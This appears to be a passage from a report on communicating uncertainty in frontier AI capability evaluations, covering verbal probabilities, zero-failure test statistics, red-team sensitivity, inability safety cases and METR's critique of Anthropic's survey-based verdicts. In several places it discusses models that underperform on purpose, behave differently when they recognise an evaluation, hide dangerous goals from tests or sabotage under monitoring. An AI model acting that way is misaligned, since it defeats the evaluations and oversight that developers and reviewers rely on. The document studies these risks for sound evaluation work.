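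Words can mislead even when readers agree on the number. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 British residents took the phrases to mean probabilities of about 24% and 19%, respectively. When asked to complete a sentence with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" gave a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Participants were also more than twice as likely to think a scientist disagreed with colleagues when the scientist called an outcome "unlikely" rather than "a small possibility". In a further experiment, participants thought "unlikely" forecasts of warming rested on weaker evidence, but the difference for rainfall was too small to be conclusive.

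A developer that writes "the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold" therefore draws attention to reasons for reassurance, while one that writes "there is a small possibility that the model has crossed" draws attention to reasons for precaution, although both phrases convey much the same probability. These experiments tested climate forecasts on the general public, so the effect may be smaller on officials who read AI evaluations.

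The best-supported remedy is to put numbers next to the words. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports consistent criticism in the literature of using verbal terms alone. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC pair each word with a default range, which authors could narrow if the data allowed, as in "likely (65%–75%)". Some analysts resist this because a number looks like a measurement. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose members at first objected to adding figures such as "1/10" to their reports. The members got used to the practice over the eight-year trial, and it drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

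### Belief and plausibility

A number next to "unlikely" specifies the credence but does not show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two numbers that together show what the evidence leaves open.

He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one side certainly has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly have none, which leaves four that could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. In this technical sense, belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

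Plausibility(claim) = 1 − Belief(the claim is false)

The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance. If you looked at the other three sides, both numbers would equal the probability.

Suppose an evaluator judges that 0.1 of the evidence supports the claim that a model has crossed a threshold, and 0.6 supports the claim that it has not. The remaining 0.3 fits either claim, perhaps because the model failed some tasks for reasons nobody has identified. Belief in a crossing is then 0.1, and its plausibility is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The evaluator can treat these as lower and upper bounds on the probability of a crossing.

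A single probability requires a rule for dividing the undecided 0.3. Lohn's conversion divides it in the same proportion as the rest of the evidence, which gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. Splitting it equally gives 0.1 + 0.15, or 25%. The evidence does not favour either rule, so an evaluator who reports only 14% or 25% has added an assumption that did not come from the tests.

Bounds make that addition visible. They also distinguish judgements that a single number would merge. Lohn notes that a probability of 0.25 for a catastrophe could come from an expert with evidence of 0.25 for it, 0.75 against it and no ignorance, or from one with evidence of 0.001 for it, 0.003 against it and 0.996 undecided. The plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. For an evaluator with no relevant evidence, the bounds are 0 and 1, whereas a single probability,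 such as 50%, would suggest knowledge the evaluator doesn't have.

The vocabulary also fits phrases that developers already use. A developer that cannot rule out a capability has found its plausibility too high to dismiss, but may still have little evidence that the model has it. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

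The approach becomes harder to use when evidence conflicts. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts assign weights of 0.15 and 0.20 to a catastrophe and the rest to "no catastrophe". Multiplying their weights gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on its absence. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both about 0.04. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. An analyst could therefore report either a negligible risk or a substantial one from the same two opinions. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and cautions that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on probability when evidence conflicts.

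Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, reply that a decision still needs one number. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the chance of a crossing exceeded 20%. Bounds of 10% and 40% don't tell it whether to add them, and either choice treats the chance as if it were on a particular side of 20%. Bayesians would prefer the developer to choose a number openly and defend it. They can also express ignorance without bounds by using a wide distribution such as Beta(1, 19). Lohn answers that distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify, though he accepts that estimates of belief and plausibility might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them.

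The Bayesian reply is right that the developer needs a single number when it decides, unless both bounds fall on the same side of the cut-off or the developer has a rule for acting on bounds directly. But this does not justify publishing only that number. If the developer also reports the bounds, 0.1 and 0.4, outsiders can see how much of the number came from evidence and divide the rest their own way.

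### What would count as crossing

All of these numbers are meaningful only if "the model has crossed the threshold" is a definite claim. Decision analysts check this with the clarity test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future ones, but will not interpret vague words. The claim passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it is true without asking what it means. If it fails, people who give probabilities for it may be answering different questions.

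An earlier Anthropic threshold fails the test. Anthropic set it at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at ...". To decide whether a model could replace such a researcher, the clairvoyant would need answers to several questions:

- Does "fully" mean every task, or would 95% of them be enough?
- How often may a senior colleague step in, given that human beginners also need help?
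- Is the job the one that beginners do now, with AI tools, or the one they did before those tools existed?
- Does the model have to manage with today's scaffolding, or with whatever engineers could build for it in a few months?
- Does it count if the model can do the work only at ten times the cost of a salary?

Unclear wording can also distort one person's credence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has crossed a threshold on a strict reading and a 40% chance on a lenient one, and considers each reading equally likely to be the intended one. The overall credence is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%, which is not the right figure for either reading. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about the wording, and further tests of the model would not reduce that part.

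The people making the judgement have to fill in what the threshold leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The relevant question was whether the model had less than a 50% chance of being a "drop-in L4" (L4 is a staff grade) within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffolding or tools. This was more specific than the threshold itself, but respondents still had to decide what "drop-in" and "modest" meant, and an estimate of 45% would count the same as an estimate of 1%. METR also notes that one of the 16 never directly answered that the chance was below 50%.

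The following version would come much closer to passing. On 1 March, Anthropic draws 50 tasks at random from those it gave to entry-level researchers in the previous quarter. The model attempts them with the tools the company then uses, for no more than a researcher's time would cost and with at most one hour of help per task. It has crossed the threshold if three senior researchers, who do not know whether a person or a model did the work, accept at least 45 of the results by majority vote. The clairvoyant could say whether the model will cross, and Anthropic could find out on 2 March or soon after.

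A question this precise can fail to match the broad threshold. A model might complete 45 of the 50 tasks and still be unable to choose a sensible next project, or it might complete only 30 but speed up research a great deal by doing those very fast. As with a limit on perplexity, someone would still have to judge where the danger begins. Developers can keep the broad threshold to state what they fear and attach precise questions to it, each with its own credence.

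ODNI similarly tells analysts to reduce ambiguity by addressing the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, because clear statements can later be checked for accuracy. Unless a forecast answers a clearly defined question, nobody can say afterwards whether it was right, and it cannot help show how well the forecaster's stated confidence matches events.

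## From failed tests to a claim that a capability is absent

When a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, or at a proxy for it, the failures alone support only an upper limit on how often the model succeeds at tasks like the ones it tried. They are not enough to support the conclusion the developer would like to draw, that the model cannot do the dangerous task.

### What a run of failures supports

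Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. A model with a 1% success rate would still fail all 60 attempts 55% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. For more than about 30 attempts, this limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. Lowering the limit to 1% requires about 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000.

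The limit covers only tasks drawn from the same pool as the 60. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model's harmful outputs might all come from a kind of request that testers almost never sample but users often make. The tests would then find no harmful outputs even if the model did harm in most real conversations, so they put no upper limit on harm in real use without an assumption that links the two. Kaur also compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 requests from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Those requests came from ordinary use, however, and attackers' prompts may be closer to the benchmarks.

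Sixty attempts can also carry less information than 60 independent ones, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If the model tried six tasks ten times each and all ten attempts at a task always had the same result, the evaluators have made only six independent observations, and the upper limit is 39%. For milder clustering, a standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per cluster and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ten attempts per task and ρ = 0.1, 60 attempts carry about as much information as 32 independent ones, which would raise the limit to roughly 9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the clusters themselves where clustering is substantial.

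Evaluators who need a best estimate of the success rate, rather than an upper limit, have to combine the test results with what they believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates. After 60 failures, an evaluator who started from Beta(1, 1) would give the next attempt a 1.6% chance of success, while one who started from Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, would give it 0.8%. The article also argues against using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate, because this can backfire in later calculations. For example, a developer that used the 5% limit for this attack and a measured rate for another might put its safeguards in the wrong place.

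### How sensitive the test was

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who summarise drug trials, recommends that when a trial reports no harmful events, reviewers ask how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, while the thoroughness of the methods corresponds to an evaluation's sensitivity.

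Let p now be the credence, before testing, that the model has the capability, and s the sensitivity. If the test never gives a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the credence after a failed test:

P(capable | failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If p = 0.2, then 20 out of 100 models have the capability. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses 2 of those 20, and all 80 models without the capability fail it. So 2 of the 82 models that fail have the capability, or 2.4%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the share rises to 10 of 90, or 11%.

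| Credence before the test | After a failed test, s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

A second failed test with a sensitivity of 0.5 would reduce the 11% to about 6% if the causes of a miss in one test were unrelated to those in the other. If both tests lacked the same tool, the second failure might add no evidence.

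Evaluators seldom know s. The most direct way to estimate it is to run the evaluation procedure several times on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and count how often the procedure detects it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. For a capability that no model yet has, evaluators could give the proxy task to people who can do the real one. This would show whether the proxy is too hard, but would reveal little about how well the evaluators elicit capabilities from a model. They could also train a model to hide a capability and ask a separate team to find it.

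Past misses are also evidence of how sensitive a test is. GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher on memory errors with better scaffolding, and models solved some cyber tasks only when AISI raised the token budget. Both results suggest that the earlier tests had low sensitivity.

Red teams are groups of people who look for ways to make a model behave harmfully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that they sometimes miss vulnerabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the members of the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results substantially. Evaluators can estimate a team's sensitivity, the share of existing flaws it finds, by comparing several teams. If two teams working separately each find 20 flaws and have 10 in common, each has found half of what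 the other found, which suggests a sensitivity of about 0.5. The estimate will be too high if the teams share blind spots.

Small samples limit all of these methods. An evaluation that detects the capability in ten out of ten positive controls could, at 95% confidence, have a sensitivity as low as 74%. With p = 0.2, a failed test would then leave a 6% probability that the model has the capability. The control may also differ from the model under test, so someone has to judge how well the measured sensitivity applies to that model. Kaur points out that if the tested model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation, the rate measured on the control will be too high.

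### What a clean red-team result can prove

Some critics have concluded that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur disagrees and calculates for which harms a clean result is informative. The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces a harmful output: an unacceptable rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, set at half of p₁. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate change by the factor

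Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A factor of 1 means the result provides no evidence, and a factor of 0.1 divides the odds by ten. The table applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Factor after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
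| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

For common harms, a clean result is strong evidence. An unacceptable rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so even a single harmful output would count in the model's favour, though less strongly than a clean result. For rates below about 1 in 750, a single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, too few for a clean result to cut the odds of an unacceptable rate tenfold when that rate is 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons of mass destruction is that rare, since the rates are largely unmeasured. If it is, Kaur advises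 evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The number of prompts needed depends on which rates the evaluator wants to tell apart. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero takes about 23,000 prompts with no harmful answers, half as many as in the table but still far more than any of the eight suites contains. The number also depends on scoring, because a stricter judge who counts borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate and may make it high enough for a benchmark to detect.

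One reproduced example of a harmful output almost settles that a model can produce it, if the test procedure rarely gives false positives. Finding no harmful output across a set of ordinary prompts is barely any evidence that the model can't produce it, because a capable model would probably have produced none on those prompts either.

A skilled red team can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose its campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A starting probability of 20% would fall to 2.7%. If the campaigns also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and the probability would fall only to 14%. Kaur invented these rates to show why the share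 of successful attacks is a poor measure of a red team: a team that breaks almost every model, safe or not, learns little when it fails to break one.

A campaign also counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last answer. Kaur thinks evaluators using this method are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting those prompts as a hundred trials. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with the information about clustering needed to interpret it.

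### An inability argument, premise by premise

To conclude from such results that a system is safe to release, a developer needs more premises. An inability argument concludes that a system is safe in some respect because it could not cause the relevant harm even if it or its user tried. Developers can make this argument in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument as a list of capability red lines with evidence that the system crosses none of them.

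*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyber attacks. The argument's conclusion is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In the main example, the system must not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The paper itself presents most of the objections to this argument. It calls them defeaters, meaning reasons a claim may fail despite the evidence for it.

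| Premise | Support | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can contain new kinds of attack | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency shutdown | Harm may come faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product |
| The evaluators have found the easiest ways to do harm with known kinds of attack | Published risk research and outside review | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
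| The proxy tasks and pass marks match the real danger | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert opinion | Under commercial pressure, evaluators may pick tasks that the model does badly |
| The test setups cover how attackers would use the model | Expert opinion | Nobody knows how many setups are enough |
| The model scored no higher than an apprentice | The result, checked by a second reviewer | The evaluators may have made an error in running or reading the test |
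| The evaluators drew out as much ability as attackers could | Tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts until the gains shrink | Attackers may have undisclosed techniques or private training data |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning on examples of success | A scheming model might resist the training, or the examples might suit it badly |

Only the premise about the score rests mainly on measurement. A serious objection is that attackers may have secret techniques and private data, but developers can partly answer it with a safety margin. If they set the pass mark well below the dangerous level, an attacker who gets somewhat more out of the model will still fall short of that level.

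A margin does not help if the evaluators tested the wrong thing. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system unable to help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. Like the precursor argument, this assumes that models gain abilities in a known order. But a model might be poor at an attack that people find easy and good at one they find hard.

Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for new attacks this premise relies on catching them in time. Part of what Goemans and colleagues present as an inability argument is therefore an argument about how quickly the developer responds. A developer that has released a model's weights, the files anyone needs to run it, cannot respond by taking the model offline.

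Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could underperform on purpose. Apollo's later test of GPT-5.5 gives evaluators more reason to check this premise. Goemans and colleagues also assume some claims without evidence, including that weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways to miss an ability.

### How doubt adds up

The template treats each claim as simply true once the evidence is good enough. Goemans and colleagues suggest that probabilities would be more accurate, but probabilities make a long argument look weak. If a conclusion needs five claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, all five hold with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, provided the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the probability that at least one claim fails can still be no greater than the sum of the separate doubts:

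P(all claims true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here each d is the probability that a claim is false. If five claims each have a 5% chance of being false, the probability that all five are true is at least 75%, however they depend on one another. It is exactly 75% if no two claims can be false together, and 95% if all five would be false for the same reason. For twenty such claims, the probability is 36% if they are independent, and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

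These figures are about whether the argument holds, and the model may lack the capability even if it doesn't. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of having the capability if at least one of the five claims is false. The chance that it lacks the capability is then 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.8, or about 95%. However, the 20% has to be estimated from something other than the failed argument.

### Assurance 2.0 applied to the cyber argument

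In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in the cyber argument using Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for judging safety cases in other industries. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby tie confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that people have considered and dealt with.

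Under this method, the developers first write the argument so that each conclusion follows from the claims below it, and state any assumption this requires as a separate claim. They then search for defeaters, and finally decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. They introduce probabilities only after the argument has been found logically sound.

Barrett and colleagues focused on the branch about new kinds of attack, using hypothetical details. Its main claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. This rests on three lower claims: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more. Each lower claim has supporting evidence and a side-claim, such as that a shutdown drill represented real conditions. A final side-claim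 is that no time passes between the steps.

The lowest-level claims need probabilities. Some follow almost directly from the evidence, such as what a model scored, but others are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. For these, Barrett and colleagues propose structured rounds of expert estimates, which they tried with language models in place of experts. The calculation uses invented values.

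| Lower claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the three products together, and then by 0.8 for the side-claim that no time passes between steps, gives 0.17 for the seven-day claim. The doubts in the seven elements add up to 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum probability is zero. Barrett and colleagues found that each of the seven elements would need a probability of about 99.3% for either method to reach 95%. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for forecasts about a new technology, and the full argument has many more elements than this fragment.

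A high credence that a capability is absent can also come mostly from the prior. If the prior probability of the capability is 20% and the test has a sensitivity of 0.5, a failed test raises the credence that the model lacks the capability only from 80% to 89%. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares the credences before and after the evidence, for instance by taking the logarithm of their ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how large the difference must be.

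Some defeaters, such as a report that a model has broken into a company's network, contradict the claim directly. Others, such as a log showing that the model's tools crashed during the test, cast doubt on the evidence. A reviewer might also accept the result but find the test network too unlike a real one to support the conclusion. Assurance 2.0 treats the attacked claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until the developers refute the defeater or accept it as a minor remaining doubt.

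Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for their own system, so they want people with the opposite aim to search for defeaters, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

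The numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate. One defeater in the example is that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks. Refuting it would raise the probability of the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85 and the result from 0.17 to 0.25. Another is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting that would raise the result only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues score each defeater by adding its probability of being right to the gain from refuting it, then dividing by the effort needed to settle it. The detection problem scores 1.38 and the shutdown problem 0.85, so the team should start with detection. The ranking depends on weights that the team chooses.

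Accepting a remaining doubt can be as hard as quantifying it, because Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk it poses. If the doubt is that monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, they have to estimate the harm from an attack they cannot describe.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy absolute figure for the whole argument is not yet possible. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are best used to compare versions of an argument. They still recommend estimating them, because doing so forces developers to state hidden assumptions and look for objections systematically. Practitioners are sceptical of the numbers too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom one had a positive view of quantitative methods and 13 had negative views. One alternative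 is to report how many of the known defeaters the team has resolved, such as seven out of eight. This avoids invented probabilities, but it doesn't show how much the unresolved defeater matters.

Some of the pessimism comes from how the method combines claims. Every added claim lowers the result, so a team that splits a vague step into several explicit ones can get a lower figure for a more careful argument. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections, but these bring back the subjectivity that the calculation was meant to control. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim raise the figure. If monitoring of criminal chat groups and shared reports from company security teams would each detect 80% of attacks, and they miss attacks independently, together they would detect 96%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same attacks, so developers need evidence about that overlap before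 they can claim the higher figure.

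## Verdicts in published assessments

When developers and evaluators report whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, they usually use a phrase and rarely give a probability. These phrases commit them to very different claims.

| Wording | Example | What the author asserts | What the author leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does not cross" (a rule-out) | Claude Opus 4.6, automated AI research | The model is below the threshold | How large a chance of error was acceptable |
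| "Cannot rule out" | GPT-6 Astra, Critical cyber capability, August 2026 | The evidence does not exclude a crossing | Whether a crossing is likely or remote |
| "Treat as having" | Claude Opus 5, known chemical and biological weapons | The safeguards for the threshold apply | Whether the model has crossed it |
| "Very low but not negligible" | Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | The risk is small, given the safeguards | Any number |
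| "Low risk if trends hold" | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, further development | The risk is small unless progress jumps | How likely a jump is |

Proof that Opus 4.6 could do the job named in its threshold would refute the first verdict. Hardly anything could refute the second.

### A rule-out based on sixteen answers

Anthropic used to rely on benchmark tasks to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which those tasks could no longer easily rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that none of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with current or near-future scaffolding.

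Five of the 16 had first chosen an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them again and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic argued that the threshold was very high, requiring robust competence over long projects, and believed that Opus 4.6 lacked the broad, collaborative problem-solving of a human research engineer. But it also thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding were close to the threshold, and some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet it with sufficiently powerful tools. On one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the result achieved with the standard one.

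Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the threshold, yet cited "uncertainty around whether this threshold has been reached" as a reason for extra precautions. Crossing it would have required two safeguards: a security standard that Anthropic already applied to the model, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic prepared a report to meet the second requirement anyway. Few of the required safeguards would therefore have been missing if the determination was wrong.

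### What the answers could support

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument Anthropic based on this survey. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed at most a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical.

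It considered the answer options a significant problem because the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered such a wide range. After the follow-up, 15 respondents had chosen that answer and one had never answered directly. The group's average credence could be as high as 53% if the 15 were all close to 50% and the other respondent was at 100%. In the first round, if the five other answers all meant 50% or more, the average was somewhere between 16% and 66%.

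METR proposed adding the option "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. If all 16 respondents had chosen the new option, their average estimate would have been below 1%. Anthropic would still have needed some reason to think its staff were good judges of the question.

METR doubts that the survey answers from Anthropic's staff are reliable, based on randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity, and regards this as another significant problem. It is especially sceptical of people's estimates of what better elicitation could achieve with a model they have used only briefly. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR warned that there were reasons to doubt so large a gain. If Anthropic's staff also overrate AI, their survey may have erred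 on the side of caution. But nobody can say how far to correct such answers, or in which direction, without evidence of how they compare with reality.

METR thought the survey's wording might push answers the other way, leading people to understate the model's abilities. It recommended more neutral phrasing, though it rated the problem as minor. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and respondents read in the introduction that their answers were a main input in ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

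It also classed the follow-up as a minor problem. Anthropic sent direct messages only to people whose answers implied a higher risk, and employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. But a one-sided follow-up can bias the result even without pressure, because someone who had chosen the lowest answer by misreading the question would not have been asked to reconsider.

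METR also rated the small sample as a minor problem. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 participants at random and all of them had agreed, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR asked for a larger sample in future, and for details of what access participants had to the model and for how long.

The public summary of the survey was also inaccurate. Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although it told METR that the person who never answered directly "was clearly answering something different". In a post accompanying its two versions of the review, METR (2026) said the summary counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also expected Anthropic to specify that the question had asked about "modest" improvements in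 scaffolding.

METR identified two gaps in the argument that better survey answers would not have closed. Anthropic assumed that AI research was a good early indicator for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. A model might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction.

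### Agreement on other grounds

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any dangerous field during months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of internal use, results from a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

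When Anthropic released the model in February, those months of public use had not happened. METR's agreement in May therefore supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but not the February decision to rely on the survey. Developers can't base a release decision on evidence from public use, and such evidence comes too late if the danger arises from using a model internally.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had reached a similar position on the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. He thought the model was very likely below the thresholds for AI research, biological weapons and cyber attacks, but said he would have been much less sure from the card alone. He relied heavily on assuming some continuity with earlier models, including that Opus 4.5 was not a big increase in scale. He also relied on METR's time horizon results and on guesses about how Anthropic had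 run its tests and survey.

The criterion for that earlier survey was that most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most put its uplift below threefold. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter of employees thought the model could do the job, it would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. In the first round of the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 respondents (31%) did not choose the lowest answer. How worrying that is depends on whether they had misunderstood the question, as Anthropic concluded some of them had, or changed their minds when asked again.

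Continuity is reasonable evidence if the previous model is well understood and the new one is a small step beyond it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 uses a similar argument about the model's goals, which it says requires long experience with a predecessor that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable and gave no warning signs. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the argument would cover all its future models. Small steps also add up. If each model were 10% more capable than the last on some measure, capability would more than double in eight releases, although every comparison with the previous model would look reassuring.

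### "Very low but not negligible"

The phrase comes from the same report, which is about sabotage. Anthropic uses that term for an AI model acting on its own to manipulate an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Whether a model could do this depends partly on its capabilities, but the report also argues from its goals and from the safeguards around it:

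- Models trained with Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently across situations.
- Anthropic's tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- Its limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans makes ambitious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

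A verdict on risk can therefore stay the same when a model crosses a capability threshold, if the safeguards are strong enough. It can also get worse even if the model's capabilities don't change, for example when an organisation gives the model more access and less supervision.

Anthropic gives no range for "very low". The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers probabilities up to 10%, but few people would call a 10% risk of contributing to a catastrophe very low. Two readers could both endorse the verdict even if one took the phrase to mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. METR (2026) endorsed it after a separate review, despite reservations about several of the supporting claims and an impression that some problematic behaviours might remain undetected. We can't tell from that endorsement how close METR's estimate was to Anthropic's.

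A phrase this broad can also hide a change in risk. As of July 2026, Anthropic still described the overall risk from misaligned actions as very low, but "higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Without that comparison, readers would not have known that the risk had risen. Anthropic later attributed one of its assessments in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

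### "Treat as having", and verdicts by comparison

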